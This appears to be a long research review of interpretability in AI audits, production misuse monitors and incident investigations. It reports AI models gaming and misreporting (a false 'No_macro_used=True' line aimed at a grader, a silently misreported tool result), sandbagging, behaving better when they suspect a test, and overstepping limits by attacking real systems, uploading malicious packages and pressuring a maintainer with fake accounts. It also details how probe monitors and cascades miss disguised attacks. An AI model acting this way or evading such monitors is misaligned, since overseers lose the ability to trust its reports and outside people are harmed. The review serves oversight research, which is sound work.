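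Some tools also distracted the investigator from methods that worked. When it read summaries from Petri, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of the Petri runs, it used those questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised in chat-only runs. The investigator found one behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but only 37 with Petri. Petri did help with models that deferred to users who were wrong, raising the number of runs that found this behaviour from 17 to 41.

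Finally, evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the fault, as the judge did, than when you have to choose among all the faults a model might have, as the investigator did. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators interpreted it as sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, and gave the wrong answer. The missed SAE feature for competitive programming was a similar failure.

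To make the raw SAE output usable, Sheshadri and colleagues discarded features that described grammar or formed no coherent theme, and tuned this filter on 12 of the models. They expect more capable agents may narrow the gap, so their results with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could underestimate what a more capable agent would gain from the same signal.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. Training a model intensively on one subject changes a small, recognisable part of its activations. Researchers can sometimes guess the subject by comparing activations before and after this training, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw that emerged gradually from many kinds of training data might leave no such trace.

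Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make its internals harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that each showed the same planted habit 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, and the other repeated itself. The logit lens found words related to the habit more often in the first model. Across 19 such models, its success correlated at 0.76 with how much general knowledge the model had kept. A white-box tool may therefore do badly in a benchmark because the benchmark's models are damaged.

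Wang and colleagues recommend checking general ability and natural-looking output, as well as the planted behaviour. They also suggest averaging the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

Setting q to 1 keeps the flaw at full strength, and lowering q makes the model more like an ordinary one. The aim is to find a value of q that keeps the flaw but undoes most of the damage.

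Some planted flaws may be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 AuditBench models in 2026, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B did. AuditBench's main results come from larger Llama models, but the screening suggests that investigators may sometimes fail because the behaviour hardly appears. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in their KTO data, which had taught some models to write the user's replies as well as their own. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

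These audits address doubts about realism mainly by testing tools on models trained in several ways. The white-box results are weak by that standard, because the average gain appeared only on the easiest group of models. Anthropic calls the 2025 game a toy model and advises caution about the NLA's success in it.

Investigators in these audits also know that there is a flaw to find. When flawed models are rarer, a smaller share of an audit's flags are correct. Suppose an audit flags 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. In a group of 100 models, 30 of its 40 flags would be correct if 50 models were flawed, but only 3 of its 22 flags would be correct if 5 were flawed.

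Researchers can test for false alarms by including harmless decoys. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025) used five models, of which three were decoys and two sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did badly on tests of ability. The investigators classified only one model correctly at first, and two after they could train the models further. Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbagging models, and 33.0% of its answers described sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar models that didn't sandbag. This difference is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence that any one model is sandbagging.

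Auditing worked much better in a game with a more obvious flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

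The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This audit relied on what the models did and wrote, so white-box tools would have added little. However, Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and they warn that a model that can recognise an audit might behave well until it is over.

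## Measurements from monitors running in products

A monitor checks requests or answers for as long as a product runs, so it can catch misuse that an audit before release can't, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack six months later. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published measurements of such monitors in January 2026. Both use probes on the activations that their models compute while serving users, and these are the clearest cases of everyday use of a model's internals. The probes look for misuse by users, which is easier to detect than a hidden objective in the model because developers can write or collect thousands of examples of harmful requests.

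### Why a product can afford to check everything

A probe adds almost no computation to a request, because the model has already computed the probe's input activations. It can also produce a new score at each token, so the product can stop an answer partway through.

A company can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade. In the simplest design, the probe scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold to the language model, which makes the final decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses two thresholds. The cascade allows exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model.

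In the simple design, a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second reading, and the user never notices it. The developer can therefore set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges, even if the probe also flags many harmless ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a product handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The probe catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The second stage has the same rates, and its errors are independent of the probe's.

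| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Passed on by the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The probe would work poorly on its own, since more than 99% of its alarms are false. It works well as a filter because the language model then has to process only about 10,100 exchanges, or 1% of the traffic. Running the language model alone on all the traffic would catch 95 harmful exchanges but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, at roughly 100 times the cost. The cascade misses five more harmful exchanges but cuts false alarms a hundredfold, because it flags an exchange only when both stages do.

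With N exchanges, a harmful share p, catch rates c₁ and c₂, and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the calculation is

true alarms = N × p × c₁ × c₂

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

These formulas assume that the two stages make independent errors, which is optimistic. A student's question about how a famous data breach worked might look suspicious to both. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless exchanges that the probe passed on, there would be about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100, and only 4% of all alarms would be correct. The relevant false-alarm rate for the second stage is therefore its rate on harmless exchanges that the probe has flagged, which a developer can't learn by testing the two stages separately on ordinary traffic.

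The developer also has to choose the first threshold. If a lower one let the probe catch 99% of harmful exchanges while passing on 5% of harmless ones, the cascade would catch 94 harmful exchanges instead of 90. But the second stage would have to read five times as much, and it would raise about 500 false alarms unless the developer made it stricter.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and ordinary programmers ask similar ones. The probes are applied only to the user's input, not to the model's answer.

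The main obstacle was that Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, while the training examples were short. A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose every token in a 500-token harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The request averages 10 on its own, but the average falls to less than 0.006 when the request is inside a 900,000-token prompt that is mostly harmless code. In the researchers' tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in long prompts.

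Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, a 500-token prompt will almost never contain one, while a 900,000-token prompt will contain at least one about 59% of the time. One probe that used maximum scores caught every harmful request in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

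Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, but those trained only on short prompts still missed 88% of the harmful long ones. The design that the researchers selected for further tests slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average at each position, and uses the highest result. A harmful passage can then stand out in a long prompt, while a single stray token has less influence.

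The team also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible score, and independently produced designs based on maximum scores.

| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
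|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
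| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Averaging linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The weighted error also covers other test sets, including long conversations and disguised requests. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to flag almost no ordinary users. The three Gemini models in the table were black-box monitors, each given written instructions to classify the prompt.

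By this measure, the best probes came close to Flash and Pro and beat the cheaper Flash Lite, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. The small gap could still matter in a product. On short coding prompts, the sliding-window probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 in a million, compared with about 3,000 for Flash. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But when another language model had disguised the attacks, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say all their monitors remain far from robust against determined attackers.

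Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower error than the new designs, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. A probe's training cost can therefore become significant once a product accepts very long inputs.

The results also depended on engineering choices. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The typical gain from this selection was small, and the choice of design made more than 13 times as much difference. A company that tried only the averaging probe would have concluded that probes fail on long prompts.

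The lowest error came from a cascade that paired a probe with Flash, which received about 8% of prompts. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. However, the error rates in the table come from test sets, some of them built from real traffic with personal details removed. These rates can be used to compare the designs, but they don't measure how many harmful requests the live probes stop.

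### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic has tested its system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including on a month of real traffic. The system's predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used language models to check users' prompts and the model's answers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

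In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate checks with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the prompt. This made the system more robust but increased the computation it needed by half. They then put a smaller language model in front of the classifier as a filter, and finally replaced that filter with a linear probe that uses activations from every layer of the protected model.

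The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges began with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one turned dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest probe scores, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm.

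In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

| System | Added computing, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found by testers |
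|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction in computing compared with the single classifier, but only part of that is due to the probe. The cascade without a probe had already reduced computing by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and more efficient software. Comparing the two cascades is the fairest test of the probe's impact, and it shows a reduction of about eightfold.

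That eightfold reduction follows from how much computing each component uses. In the older cascade, the small language model processed all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computing, while the larger classifier processed about 10% of the traffic and accounted for the other 23%. The probe nearly eliminates the small model's share. It also passes on only 5.5% of the traffic, which cuts the larger classifier's share to about 13%, or one-eighth, of the original total. If the previous generation still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add about 0.8%.

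Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one is an increase measured per conversation and the new one is a share of individual queries. Their own version of the previous system refused 0.073% of queries. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, compared with 0.050% for the cascade with one, a difference of about 140 queries per million. On these figures, the probe saved a large amount of computation but slightly increased refusals.

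The testers found the fewest serious jailbreaks per attempt in the final system, after about 1,736 hours of work, and none that worked on all eight target questions. But this rate is based on a single jailbreak, compared with two and five in the other two new systems, and chance could easily explain differences between such small counts. The evidence suggests that the cheaper system is about as robust as the ones it replaced, but support for the claim that it is more robust is weaker.

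A separate test suggests why a probe and a language model work well together. On about 7,000 exchanges collected from earlier testers, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the two worked better than combining two language models, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two language models' scores were with each other. The worked example's assumption of independence is therefore more accurate for a probe and a language model than for two language models, though some correlation remains. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to score it, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

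Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% and 5.5% figures in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system scores real exchanges but doesn't control what users receive. This gives much better evidence about refusals and cost than a test set does. It can't show how attackers would adapt once the system began to block them, so Anthropic also paid testers to try to get past it.

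### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented product outside the AI laboratories is an AI agent platform run by Rakuten, the Japanese internet company. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before other software processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that Rakuten deployed a detector based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the performance figures come from tests before deployment. Goodfire built the detector and sells this kind of work, although several Rakuten employees co-wrote the report.

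The detector takes its activations from a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user. It passes those activations through an SAE and applies a classifier trained on the resulting features. Rakuten therefore pays for an extra model to process every message, a cost that Google's and Anthropic's probes avoid. But a company can use this arrangement even if it rents its main model and has no access to the weights.

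For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the detector on invented messages and tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probes missed less personal data in the real messages than probes on the raw activations. This is the opposite of what Smith and colleagues found for harmful requests. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference: the gap between invented and real messages may be larger than the gaps in earlier studies, the SAE had a smaller dictionary, the task was to label individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE probes did not have this advantage.

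In Goodfire's comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51% when prompted to find personal data, while the SAE probe on the same model's activations scored 96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that really are personal data and the share of personal data that gets flagged. The probe was also about 10 times cheaper than prompting GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than prompting Claude Opus 4.1, and both models did about as well as the probe. A Goodfire customer story gives the smaller ratio as 15 rather than 10.

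But a small model with a prompt is a weak baseline. Goodfire also trained a conventional text classifier for the same task, based on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. The classifier matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them when finding at least half of each piece was enough.

Goodfire accepts that some companies should choose the conventional classifier, but argues that probes are easier to extend to later tasks. Once the second model is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of sensitive content at almost no extra running cost and without affecting the existing probes, whereas a conventional classifier needs more training or a companion model. That argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but Rakuten's deployment, as reported, covers only personal data.

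### A research system at Barclays

The bank Barclays built a system to monitor AI agents, but it was not in live use. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, described it in October as a "research setup". The method comes from *Beyond the Black Box* by Tatsat and Shater (2026), two quantitative analysts at the bank. It is meant to check an AI agent just before the agent uses a tool, such as software that looks up a price or places a trade.

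Their system averages the activations over the last 32 tokens before the agent acts and converts them into SAE features. One probe predicts whether the task needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. In the planned deployment, the bank could pause the agent if it was about to answer without a tool when the first probe indicated that one was needed. The bank could also require a person's approval for a high-risk action. Tatsat and Shater trained and tested the probes on public collections of agent transcripts, using the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

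Probes on the raw activations predicted better than probes on SAE features, as in most of the controlled comparisons. The analysts kept the SAE because a bank has to explain its controls to auditors, and a list of labelled features gives an auditor more to examine than a single score. They also switched off the most important features to see how much the probe's prediction changed. As they acknowledge, this test shows what the probe relies on, but not what causes the agent to choose a tool.

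Simple software might do some of what the risk probe does. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using groups of keywords, with lookups, for example, treated as low risk and outgoing messages as high risk. An agent's tool call is text that other software has to carry out, so that software could check the call for the same keywords and hold back risky calls. The risk probe would have to add something to that check, perhaps by warning earlier or recognising a dangerous action with an innocent name. The case for the probe for missing tool calls is stronger, because there is no call to inspect when an agent fails to make one.

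### What the error rates leave out

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how often a system is right. At a rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's system would refuse 500 of every million queries. If 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes. If 5,000 were harmful, the system would miss at least 4,500 of them. To tell which case is closer to the truth, Anthropic would have to read a large sample of the queries the system allowed.

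Probes are also limited by their labels, because they learn only the distinction that their training examples contain. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, another classifier supplied the labels, so the probe could learn that classifier's mistakes too. A company also has no reason to expect a probe trained on cyberattacks or weapons to detect fraud, or a kind of harm that nobody has thought to label. Missing these harms doesn't lower the measured catch rate, because the test set doesn't include them.

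Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic now considers it more urgent to deploy monitors that inspect activations, because its models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could miss a harmful plan that the model never puts into words, and catching such plans is one of the main reasons for wanting activation monitors. But developers have far fewer confirmed examples of these plans than of users asking about weapons, so good results against misuse don't show that a probe would catch a model hiding its intentions.

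Performance can also drift after the test. Anthropic's probe depends on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model update can affect it. A text classifier doesn't depend on the product's model, and neither does Rakuten's detector, because the smaller model it uses can stay the same when the main model changes. Users' behavior changes too, and a one-month trial can't show how error rates will change when users start to send longer prompts or write in other languages. A company would have to keep labelling new traffic to find out.

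None of these systems required anyone to explain how the model works. Google and Anthropic needed labelled examples, access to activations and a way to measure errors, but not an explanation of why a request produces a particular pattern of activations. Goodfire writes that its probe's features are very interpretable and could help expose false correlations, but it reports no results on this. Late in AlphaEvolve's search, the best programs began to include puzzling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect the cause was a line in one of their prompts asking for crazy ideas. They took one of their two AlphaEvolve probes from the very end of that search and judged it by its error rate, like all the others.

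## Case reports from release audits and incident investigations

A monitor can stop a harmful answer without anyone knowing why the model wrote it. Developers need an explanation when they are about to release a model that behaves strangely, or when a model has already done damage, so they investigate particular transcripts. Since 2025, several of these investigations have examined the model's internals.

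The published reports are the closest available record of how interpretability is used on commercial models. For each case, a reader can ask what the investigators found, which tool they used, what they decided as a result, and whether a cheaper method would have found the same thing. A successful case shows that a method can work, but not how often it does, because teams seldom publish interpretability work that found nothing.

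### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model in 2025, but that the model was far better than earlier ones at recognising tests. In the steering experiment described earlier, suppressing this recognition raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%.

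Researchers could not have obtained the second figure by reading the model's answers. The obvious black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6, the text from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) showed fewer signs of evaluation awareness. But researchers have to rewrite every scenario, and a model may still suspect that a realistic one is a test. They can reuse a steering direction across many tests.

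The 8% is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because steering can damage a model, and a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this looks suspicious", which a careful assistant needs when handling real requests. The figure is more useful as a warning that the 0% was too favorable. Transformer reported that Anthropic's researchers concluded that behaving better under observation wasn't malicious. Anthropic released the model, but it is unclear whether the experiment affected the release.

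Anthropic now publishes a related measurement for its newest models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company published little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A developer deciding on a release needs to know how much worse the model would behave without that awareness, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiment was meant to measure.

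Outside testers also struggle to tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a person in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Repeating the exercises with the newer models' test awareness suppressed might help answer this, but this requires access to their activations.

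For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the bias may be in the opposite direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test AISI ran before the model's public release, in which the model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. However, in 89% of runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave more cautiously if it thought the targets were real. Here too, AISI had to rely on what the model wrote about its own situation.

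### Faults in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The clearest example of an internal finding that led to a cause comes from the audit of Opus 4.6, which traced the model's replies in the wrong language to mismatched training examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts in which the model switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In all five, the NLA's text referred to the language the model would switch to well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. NLAs often invent details, but they would be unlikely to pick the correct language all five times by chance. The training data then confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

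Searching the training set for such mismatches would have been easy, though a person would have had to set aside harmless ones, such as requests for a translation. But an engineer would first have had to suspect the training examples, when a badly designed reward or a fault in the serving software was also a reasonable explanation. The NLA's output narrowed the search because it suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language.

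In another case from the same audit, an automated behavioural test found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools, and internal analysis helped interpret this behaviour. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

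The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A circuit analysis supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

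A developer could test much of this account without examining the model's internals, by using problems too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the model then repeated the tool's wrong answers, it had probably been relying on its own arithmetic before. That experiment wouldn't show whether the model detected the discrepancy, but the fix might be the same either way, such as further training on examples in which an assistant reports a surprising result. The internal analysis would be more useful for judging how worried to be about the model than for choosing a fix.

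In one task during its training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the script could have seen that the line was false, and a simple program could have searched for macros. The NLA's text added a possible motive by describing the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

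Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a similar motive in Opus 4.6 with a small experiment. They asked the model for a random odd number but included code in its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without the code, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. This comparison alone shows that the reward affected the answer, without any access to activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. Changing the NLA's references to reward therefore changed what the model did, which is a reason to take those references seriously, at least in this experiment.

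### Repairing emergent misalignment

Developers can also look inside a model to find out what further training has done to it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training, and found several features associated with misaligned characters. The feature they called the toxic persona had the strongest effect. Steering towards it made an ordinary model misaligned, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also predicted whether a trained model would be misaligned.

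The researchers changed the feature and observed the effect, which is better evidence than a plausible label on the feature. However, conventional further training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour, and a developer could prepare those examples without knowing that the feature existed.

The feature may be more useful as an early warning. OpenAI found that it could become more active even when a behavioural test still detected no misalignment. A company that often retrains its models could check the feature after each round, at little extra cost once it had an SAE. The alternative is to ask each new version a set of open-ended questions and read the answers, which is how other researchers discovered emergent misalignment. But OpenAI made its models misaligned on purpose, so the study can't show how often the feature would reveal a problem in a model intended for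 release.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers had to explain real attacks by AI models. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve secret text from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

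In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, to reach its fictional target. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a company's live database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

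Anthropic at first reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it decided it shouldn't have relied on the model's stated beliefs. It now attributes Mythos 5's actions to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The investigators' methods included two that read activations: an NLA and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

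| Method | What Anthropic measured | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Showing evidence out of context | Share of tool outputs that the model took as signs of a real system | 1% during the incident, 79% when separate copies saw each output alone |
| Asking questions | Share of answers that admitted possible harm | 13% normally, 27% when the model was told its answer was private |
| Editing the transcript just before the model committed to the upload | Share of replies that said the target might be real | About 11% before, 88% after adding evidence that it was real |
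| T-lens | Signs of uncertainty where the reasoning called the environment simulated | 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text |
| NLA, applied to the reasoning | Actions where the model called the environment simulated but the NLA's text called something real | 44 of 234 |
| NLA, applied to answers | Answers with repeated signs of rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 |

Most of the support for biased reasoning comes from the black-box tests. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real, so the model could read it correctly. Stronger evidence made the model much more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. When a line of output stated outright that a server was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it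 looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The internal results fit this account but are weak evidence for it, and Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. If a model writes an argument for continuing, an NLA that describes it as "building a justification for continuing" may simply be describing the text. Similarly, Mythos 5 was looking at genuine Stripe payment pages, and an NLA might describe such a page as "real" because the name is familiar, whatever the model had concluded about it. Anthropic could check this by running the NLA on an exercise in which the internet really was simulated. Without that comparison, the figure of 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret.

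The investigators made a useful comparison for another model, an unreleased research system that attacked outside computers after its practice target shut down. They asked what it would do if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers it said that it wouldn't attack but carried on with its task anyway, and the NLA showed stable signs of rationalisation in ten of them. They found no reliable signs of rationalisation in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. Ten is a small number, though, and an answer that defends carrying on will naturally contain more justification than one that stops.

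Anthropic's researchers say they trust written reasoning and answers to questions more than the internal results, because they have more experience interpreting them. Written reasoning had misled them in July, but the tests that did most to expose the mistake were also behavioural.

The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to classify them as having no real stakes. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning is an easy way to improve monitoring for this kind of incident, and it requires no access to activations.

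Anthropic's probe classifiers for hacking also did well. When scoring only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic studied in depth, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Because they respond to hacking in general, they also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, and Anthropic leaves them off during cybersecurity tests. In an ordinary product, they would probably have stopped the attacks without anyone needing to work out what the models believed.

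Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes in response to the incidents, including monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment. The company has also added exercises with no legitimate solution to its release tests, and it is expanding the training that rewards a model for giving up when a task is impossible. These changes all respond to what the models did, and Anthropic could have chosen them all without the NLA or the T-lens.

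The search for a cause in training was less successful than it had been for the language fault. Anthropic found no single cause, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises in respecting limits. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and behavioural tests showed only a small decline, a choice it now considers a mistake.

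In its system card for Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. This finding pointed towards the problem that later caused serious concern, but in the same assessment Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, and it released the model. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

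### A similar conclusion without internal analysis

AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, after deliberately giving the model internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

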